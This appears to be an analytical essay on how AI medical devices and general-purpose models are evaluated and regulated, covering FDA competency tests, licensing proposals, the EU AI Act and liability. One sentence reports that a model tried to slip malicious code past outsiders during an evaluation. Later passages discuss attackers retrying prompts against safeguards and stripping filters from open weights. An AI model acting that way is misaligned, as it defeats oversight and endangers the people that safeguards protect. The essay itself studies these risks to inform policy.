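For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their test miles and every disengagement, meaning each time a car left autonomous mode. The state didn't design the reports for comparing companies. Each company chose its own roads and conditions, and the reports left out simulations, private tracks and some testing outside California. A company with a better car could still report more disengagements than another if it tested on more difficult streets. A company could also improve its figures by having its drivers take over later, but that would make its tests more dangerous.

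Federal crash reports may be incomplete or unverified, several reports can describe the same crash, and some companies have better access to crash information than others. The reports also don't include miles driven, so the number of reported crashes can rise as a fleet grows, even if crashes per mile fall.

Lin and colleagues sort such problems into five mismatches. The event may not represent safety (construct), or nobody may know how many chances it had to occur (exposure). The conditions may differ from those in the claim (domain), the recording process may miss events or define them differently (capture), or the company being judged may control the evidence (governance).

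The same problems could affect a hospital's complaints log. If complaints about Use B fall from 12 a month to 6, the app may have improved, fewer people may be using it, or patients may have given up complaining. Lin and colleagues recommend deciding what to record before launch, because information about use and conditions may be impossible to recover later. They present no new data and leave open how well their argument applies outside driving.

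Medical device manufacturers must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals and patients can report problems too. Handley and colleagues (2024) examined 429 such reports about devices that use AI. About a quarter possibly involved the AI, and roughly another third contained too little information to tell.

Babic and colleagues (2025) found that a handful of AI devices accounted for nearly all the reports in their sample. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorized AI devices at about 1,450. Either most of these devices almost never fail or most of their failures never reach the database, and a count of reports can't show which.

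Many failures probably go unreported, because somebody has to connect the harm to the device before they can report it. If an app tells a patient to rest and the patient dies of a heart attack that night, the family may not know that the advice was wrong, and the doctor may not know that the patient used an app. Drift is also hard to detect from reports, because it changes how often a tool fails and each report describes a single event. A doctor who sees one bad summary can't tell whether the tool makes such mistakes in 1% of cases or 2%.

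Lyell and colleagues (2023) studied 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. Only 7% concerned how people used the device, but those reports were about four times as likely as the others to involve harm. The true share of problems with use may be higher, because people probably report a broken device more readily than their own misunderstanding.

### Less evidence before release in return for more afterwards

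In a 2026 paper, the FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before release if the manufacturer monitors the device more closely afterwards. Innolitics, which has asked the FDA to do this since 2024, argues that studies before release can bankrupt a company before it sells anything, and that monitoring catches failures nobody could have predicted. It also expects the FDA to get more evidence this way, because monitoring continues for as long as the product is on sale.

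The idea is older than generative AI. Lenz notes that the FDA's device centre said in earlier guidance that data collected after release could allow it to authorize a device while questions about effectiveness remain. In Lenz's experience, though, the centre has been reluctant to do so. This is one specialist's observation, not a count of decisions, but it suggests that companies shouldn't plan on a lighter review yet. As Lenz describes it, the earlier guidance also concerned doubts about whether a device works, which are easier to tolerate than doubts about whether it is dangerous.

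Monitoring protects patients only if somebody can act on a bad result quickly, and the FDA's experience with drugs is a reason for caution. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that the company ran a further trial. In 2019 that trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A software manufacturer can restore an old version in minutes, but it is less clear who would force a reluctant manufacturer to do so.

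The parties also disagree about who should do the monitoring. In September 2025, the FDA asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use and to manage drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). MedTech Dive reports that patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and device companies wanted the FDA to use its existing rules. The American Hospital Association said monitoring should not be "overly burdensome and resource-intensive", according to the trade magazine 24x7. Reviewing 200 conversations a week at three minutes each takes ten hours of a doctor's time, which a small hospital may not have. If nobody accepts the extra work, requiring less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards would leave patients with less evidence overall.

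A national service would handle 2,995 emergencies, enough to test the limit of 1 in 1,000, in about two days instead of the hospital's three years. That speed makes the trade look better than it is. If the national app missed 1 emergency in 100, about 30 people would receive dangerous advice in those two days, and it might take weeks to trace what happened to them. Releasing the app to 1% of users first would give the operator time to react before the harm spread, but it would take about seven months to reach the same number of emergencies.

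The hospital should do most of its testing for missed emergencies before release, using past cases so that no current patient is put at risk. Those cases are imperfect, so monitoring is still necessary. Relying on monitoring after release is much easier to justify for failures that are common, mild and quick to appear, such as confusing wording or unnecessary follow-up questions. Doctors reading 200 conversations would probably notice these in the first week, and the hospital could fix them before they did much harm.

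## General-purpose models and risks without a fixed context

The hospital could describe, test and monitor its symptom app (Use B) because it had decided what the app was for. Nobody has made that decision for a general assistant like ChatGPT or Claude. The same person might use it to fix a spreadsheet and to ask about a child's rash, and the developer finds out about either use only when it happens.

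### Too many uses to test one by one

Suppose an evaluator lists 2,000 uses of a general assistant and wants to show that harmful errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100 cases of each. If each use requires 299 cases with no harmful errors, the evaluator needs about 600,000 cases. At ten minutes per case, grading would take about 100,000 hours, or about 50 years for one full-time expert. The list would still be incomplete, and much of the work would have to be repeated for the next version of the model.

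The FDA generally requires companies to show that a product is safe and effective for very specific clinical purposes. Harvard Business Review's *How to regulate generative AI in healthcare* (2024) argues that this approach won't work for generative AI. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*, reports a similar view from Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard, who say it is infeasible to evaluate every possible interaction before approval.

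The calculation exaggerates the problem, because most uses can do little harm. If a wrong answer could seriously injure someone in only 100 of the 2,000 uses, the evaluator needs about 30,000 cases, which 30 people could grade in a month. A developer can also count what people do with its product, as Anthropic did for election questions. But each use on the list has many versions. A question about chest pain may come from a nurse or a frightened teenager, and the developer can't assume that anyone will check the answer.

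### The FDA's competency approach

Medical school examiners have a similar problem, because they can't test a student on every patient the student might treat. They test knowledge and skills instead, and hospitals then supervise new doctors for several years. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that in a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach to generative AI devices that borrows from this system. A manufacturer would run benchmarks, confirm the results in clinical settings, and keep checking the device after release.

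Wilson Sonsini describes three domains for the benchmarks, plus one that applies only to agents. This table combines them with the ten elements Innolitics lists. The examples for Use B are illustrative.

| Domain | What testers examine | Example for Use B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies, staying within scope, admitting uncertainty | A patient first mentions chest pain in the fifth message |
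| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculations, communication | The app asks about blood thinners after a fall |
| Generalizability | Consistency across repeated runs, rephrasings and long conversations, and across groups of patients | "Chest feels weird" gets the same advice in English and Spanish |
| Agentic skills (agents only) | Safe planning, noticing tool errors, stopping for approval before irreversible actions | If the app could book appointments, it would notice that a booking had failed |

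A device can also fail the safety tests by refusing too much, or by sounding certain where the evidence is contested.

According to RAPS, the FDA plans to apply its competency tests to "the final user-facing device, as configured," rather than to the foundation model alone. The manufacturer would choose the elements based on the device's intended use and risk. It couldn't rely on its supplier's exam results, because the instructions, filters and interface also affect how the device performs.

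This is not very new for a product with one purpose. Lenz notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation essentially describe verification and validation, and doubts that the new terms add clarity. The hospital would recognise most of the tests it had already planned for Use B.

A shared test of how well every symptom app recognises emergencies would be new, and it would let the FDA compare their scores directly. The agency is asking whether qualified third parties could keep the test sets hidden. Hiding them matters because published questions can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then only show that the model was trained on the answers.

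Regulators have little experience with generative AI devices. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA does not appear to have authorized any, although it gave a patient-facing one a "breakthrough" designation in March 2026. UpDoc, which the FDA has cleared, is only a partial exception, because a fixed protocol determines its decisions.

### Proposals to license AI like a doctor

The FDA's approach draws on academic proposals to license clinical AI. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that the FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks, and argue that language models strain that process. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they propose that a model pass national exams and then serve a "residency" in accredited health systems. Its licence would define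 its scope of practice, and each hospital would decide what it may do within that scope. The model would retake updated benchmarks every year, and a board could suspend its licence.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related proposal in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gives the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. To get a licence, an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, then treat a set number of patients under supervision. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician, and would expire after a year or two.

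According to Innolitics, the FDA cites this proposal and an article by Patel and Blumenthal. Patel and Blumenthal describe their plan as "not a regulatory scheme but an oversight mechanism" and suggest that either the FDA or a new national board could run it. Patel works for a company that develops such models, so he has an interest in how the question is settled.

Bergman's licence specifies a task, a setting and a level of supervision, and Bressman and colleagues would add the patient population. These make up most of a context of use, so even researchers who think generative AI is too general for the FDA's usual process would license it for stated purposes. They would define those purposes more broadly, which reduces testing but can hide dangerous failures. For example, "take histories and recommend next steps" covers both sore throats and strokes, and good results on thousands of sore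 throats could hide bad results on strokes.

### What passing a medical exam shows

Licensing exams work partly because certain human abilities tend to occur together. A student who can answer hard questions about heart drugs can almost certainly tell when a patient hasn't understood, so examiners can leave many such skills untested. Nobody can safely assume that a language model that answers the same questions also has these other skills.

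DHInsights notes that an early version of ChatGPT made headlines in 2023 by passing the US medical licensing exam. The study of 1,298 members of the public found that good exam results since then have not guaranteed good results with people. The FDA's list improves on an exam designed for people in this respect, because it includes follow-up questions, long conversations and repeated runs.

Leading models already do better than typical human candidates on many written medical questions, so Bergman's exam would probably exclude few of them. Most of the protection would come from the supervised period. But even 1,000 supervised visits may include only a few strokes or heart attacks, so the clinic would need a separate test with many more emergencies.

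### What companies and doctors want

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA to evaluate performance on particular tasks under defined conditions of use, and to avoid broad claims of "competency". Its examples of such tasks include gathering information from a patient and recognising when a case needs escalation. Under its approach, evaluators would report where a system is reliable, where it isn't, and what they still don't know, without implying that the system has human-like ability.

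The FDA's elements include the same two tasks, so the two approaches would often lead to the same tests. They differ more in what a company could claim afterwards. A tester can try to refute the claim "The app recognises emergencies in adults' messages in English", but "The app is clinically competent" is much harder to refute and encourages people to trust the app with tasks that nobody tested. The Chamber's wording is therefore safer, but it doesn't help with uses that nobody has thought to list, which was the original difficulty.

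Device makers and professional groups also disagree about how much the existing rules need to change. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that AdvaMed, which represents device makers, thought the FDA already had sufficient tools, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to approval. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association notes that more than 96% of AI devices reach the market through a route that limits how many uses a company can seek approval for at a time. The association argues that this may slow adoption and raise costs as AI systems take on new uses.

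The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, adopted policies in 2026 stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In March, members submitted a resolution to the AMA asking for model legislation to stop the national federation of medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The AMA's policy conflicts with Bergman's argument that only AI working with little or no supervision can make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians.

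Doctors have expertise in this dispute but also a professional interest in it. The AMA's policy would protect patients only where supervisors have time to supervise. Requiring a doctor at a clinic that has none may leave patients with no care, so the choice of comparator matters a great deal.

The FDA's legal position is uncertain too. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, while the FDA regulates products, not the practice of medicine. Assessing a finished device for its intended use keeps the agency closer to its usual role than licensing a general model would.

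### Risks that come with the model

These proposals mainly address the risk to patients from bad advice or care. Other risks fall on people who never use the product. A hospital testing Use B has no reason to check whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network. If the developer doesn't check for these risks, probably no customer will.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows that a model often can't distinguish an honest request from a dishonest one, but not how much more a dishonest person can do with the model than without it. Evaluators can study this before anyone has built a product, as long as they specify the person, the task and the alternative to the model. Hong and colleagues, for example, compared novices' laboratory work with and without access to AI. A test of dangerous capabilities therefore also has a context, which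 describes a possible attacker instead of a customer.

Testing safeguards against deliberate misuse also requires different statistics. For Use B, the hospital estimates how often the app fails with ordinary patients, but an attacker can choose the most effective prompt and keep trying. If a safeguard fails at random in 1 of 1,000 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 1,000 tries and a 95% chance in 3,000. So a failure rate that would be acceptable for missed emergencies may be far too high for a safeguard against weapons. Evaluators need to look for the most effective attack, because a random sample of ordinary requests will probably miss it.

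A company that runs the model on its own servers can notice repeated attempts at misuse and close the account. Once it publishes the weights, it loses that option, and anyone can copy the model, remove the filters and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't recall the copies. An evaluation before release should therefore assume that somebody will do all of this. In 2025, before publishing the weights of its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to perform as well as possible on dangerous biology and cybersecurity tasks. That version still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high risk. This result was much better evidence for the decision to publish than how often the original model refused harmful requests.

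A developer's own staff may use a model before any customer does, for instance to write code or run experiments. They may give it access to training systems and security tools that no outsider can reach. The phrase "without a fixed context" doesn't quite fit this case, because the developer knows the context better than anyone, but there is no customer or regulator to ask for a description of it. Even testing can be dangerous. During an evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past outsiders.

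Evaluators have to study these risks early because a developer must decide who on its staff gets access, how to protect the weights from theft and which safeguards to build before anyone, such as a hospital, has proposed a specific use. The results can show that nobody should have access yet, or that people should have it only under certain controls, but they won't settle whether a later product is safe.

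### Fable and Mythos: one model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

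Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher risk threshold for biology, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. This judgement should also apply to Fable, which uses the same model and so should have no greater underlying ability. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

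The remaining evidence has to be gathered separately for Fable and Mythos. For Fable, Anthropic needs to know whether attackers can get around the safeguards and how often the safeguards block honest users. For Mythos, it needs to know whether applicants are who they claim to be, whether someone could steal an approved organisation's account, and how quickly Anthropic would notice misuse. Anthropic couldn't learn any of this about Mythos from tests of Fable's safeguards, even if the results were perfect. Anthropic's arrangement therefore accounts for who will use the model, although it doesn't list every job they might give it.

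Safeguards against misuse can also cause problems for ordinary customers. Suppose the hospital runs its discharge-summary tool (Use A) on Fable. A biology safeguard might block the summary for a patient with anthrax, or cause it to omit the laboratory results. This failure is hypothetical but easy to test for. If the hospital's research department had access to Mythos and someone moved Use A to it, the hospital would need to repeat the tests whose results the safeguards could affect, even though the model was the same.

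### The EU's two tracks

The EU AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. A system's intended purpose largely determines whether the high-risk duties apply. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and ensure suitable accuracy.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply whatever customers do with them. Providers must generally document a model, publish a summary of its training content and give information to companies that build on it. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test for and reduce those risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, but a regulator can know it before anyone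 has described a use for the model.

The two sets of duties now start years apart. As the National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties:

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models newly on the market | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
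| AI in certain products under other EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a large model already has to assess its systemic risks, but a company that turns the model into a triage system has until December 2027 to meet the Act's high-risk duties. Until then, the Act requires more evidence about the model than about some of its most consequential uses, although other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply.

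Neither track fully covers the hard cases. A general assistant whose provider gives it no high-risk purpose may fall only under the rules for models, even if thousands of people ask it about chest pain. The Act's preamble also suggests that a developer can use its own model for some purely internal processes without this legally counting as placing it on the market, so the Act may not cover some risks that arise inside the developer.

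The United States has also begun to consider model-level reviews. Penn LDI describes a 2026 executive order that suggests voluntary federal oversight before release for some powerful models that affect national security. Bergman objects that such a review is at the wrong level for medicine, because "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer." That is a good reason not to treat the review as evidence about Use B, but it doesn't justify dropping the review, since a hospital can't assess national security risks for the government.

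### Who supplies which evidence

Several organisations may stand between a trained model and a patient, and each can see things that the others can't. For an app like Use B, the division might look like this:

| Organisation | Evidence it is best placed to supply | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Dangerous capabilities, known weaknesses, training methods, notice of updates | The app's patients and the nurses who check its advice |
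| Product maker | Tests of the whole app, limits on missed emergencies and false alarms, a plan for changes | How the developer trained the model, and how each hospital staffs its checks |
| Hospital using the app | Its mix of patients, the nurses' catch rate, what happened after the advice | Rare failures that become visible only across many hospitals |

The hospital in the running example built Use B itself, so it has to supply the last two kinds of evidence. A hospital that bought the app would have less to do but would still need local tests. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic sepsis model as a warning.

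Covington notes that under the FDA's proposal, the device manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device. It is less clear who would monitor the device after release. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking how to divide that work among manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the tools' safety and performance, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. Chevon Rariy, a member of the FDA's digital health advisory committee, says in Craven's article that burnt-out clinicians can't realistically audit every output. The groups are right about tests of the model and the app, but a company needs the hospital's help to find out whether nurses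 still catch dangerous advice at the end of a night shift.

### Foundation model master files

A product maker may need information that its supplier won't share. The FDA already addresses this problem through its device master file programme. A supplier can send the agency confidential information about a component or material, and a device maker can refer to the file with the supplier's permission without seeing its contents.

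The 2026 discussion paper proposes a voluntary version for foundation models. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to include the model's architecture, the origins of its training data, known failures in healthcare and benchmark results for different groups of patients. The agency also wants developers to describe their safeguards, commit to giving notice of updates and state whether audit logs are available.

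If ten companies built symptom apps on the same model, the FDA could read one complete master file instead of ten partial descriptions. This would partly solve the problem that a company can't describe training data it has never seen. The apps would still need to be tested. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a master file would not authorize the model for any use, and that each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness.

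The weakness is that developers don't have to take part. FDA noted in a document for its advisory committee that foundation models may not themselves be medical devices, which limits the agency's authority over their developers. The discussion paper concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose." Innolitics suggests that a file could become a selling point. That is plausible if enough medical companies insist on one, but medicine may be a small part of a large developer's business.

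A file would also go out of date whenever the model changed, so the promise to give notice of changes may be its most useful part. A hospital or product maker can seek the same promise now in its contract, and the right to keep using a fixed version until it has tested the new one. Covington reports that the FDA is asking about contracts and technical controls of this kind.

### The dispute over liability

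Deciding who must supply evidence doesn't settle who is accountable when a patient is harmed. RAPS reported that at a 2024 meeting of the FDA's advisory committee, panel members debated whether accountability for generative AI devices was a matter for the FDA at all, or whether it might lie with manufacturers or the health systems that use the devices.

Bressman and colleagues propose linking liability to an AI system's autonomy. According to Penn LDI's summary, the supervising clinician and the institution would be liable when the AI has a restricted licence or performs a higher-risk function. Developers would become liable as the AI gained more autonomy, for example in lower-risk functions. This gives developers a reason not to overstate their products' autonomy.

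The rule works less well when supervision is only nominal. If doctors sign Use A's drafts without reading them, they and the hospital would be liable for mistakes that the doctors may have had little time to find. But if the developer were liable for everything, the hospital would have less reason to measure whether its nurses and doctors catch errors.

A better rule would assign liability to whoever controlled the cause of the harm. Suppose Use B tells a patient having a stroke to rest. The model may have failed to link the symptom to stroke, the product maker may have left the symptom out of the danger-sign filter, or the hospital may have given one nurse 90 messages an hour to approve. These causes can also combine. To determine which ones contributed, a court would need to know which version was running, what the patient typed and what the nurse saw. If nobody kept those records, liability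 may depend more on the wording of the contracts than on who could have prevented the harm.

The US Supreme Court has held that the FDA's strictest form of device approval can block many claims under state law, but that the more common clearance route generally doesn't. Most AI devices have taken the clearance route, so patients may still be able to sue their makers.

### Do the two approaches compete?

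For a product with a stated purpose, evaluations of the model and of its use mostly answer different questions. Evaluations of the model help a developer or government decide whether people should have access to it, and under what controls, while evaluations of its use help a hospital decide whether patients should rely on a particular app. A serious failure in either should stop the hospital from using the app. A good result in one can't make up for a missing result in the other, because a model that couldn't help anyone build a weapon might still miss the signs of a stroke.

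Competency tests can rule out a weak model or product before a hospital spends money on local tests, and a shared exam would let many buyers split the cost. The danger is that a company will treat a pass as a substitute for use-specific testing, since a pass is easier to advertise than a table of conditions and exclusions.

None of these approaches is enough for general assistants. Covington points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions count as medical devices. A developer that markets an assistant for general use may therefore never have to describe its medical use, even if that use is common.

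The developer could still begin with the uses that can do the most harm. It could identify them from its conversation records, write a context of use for each, and send conversations of that kind to a version with its own safeguards and tests. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT Health as a separate product shows that a developer can divide up an assistant. The product did poorly on emergencies, so a separate product isn't necessarily safe, but the separation gave outside researchers something definite to test.

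No such list will cover every use. If a developer's tests covered 90% of conversations on a service that handles 100 million a day, they would miss 10 million a day. For those, the developer has only the model's general test results from before release and whatever problems it can detect afterwards. That may be acceptable when the failure is a bad recipe or a clumsy poem, but it is less acceptable when a rare request could injure someone. The assistant's more powerful tools, such as access to payments or medical records, should therefore stay off until someone has described and tested the use that needs them.
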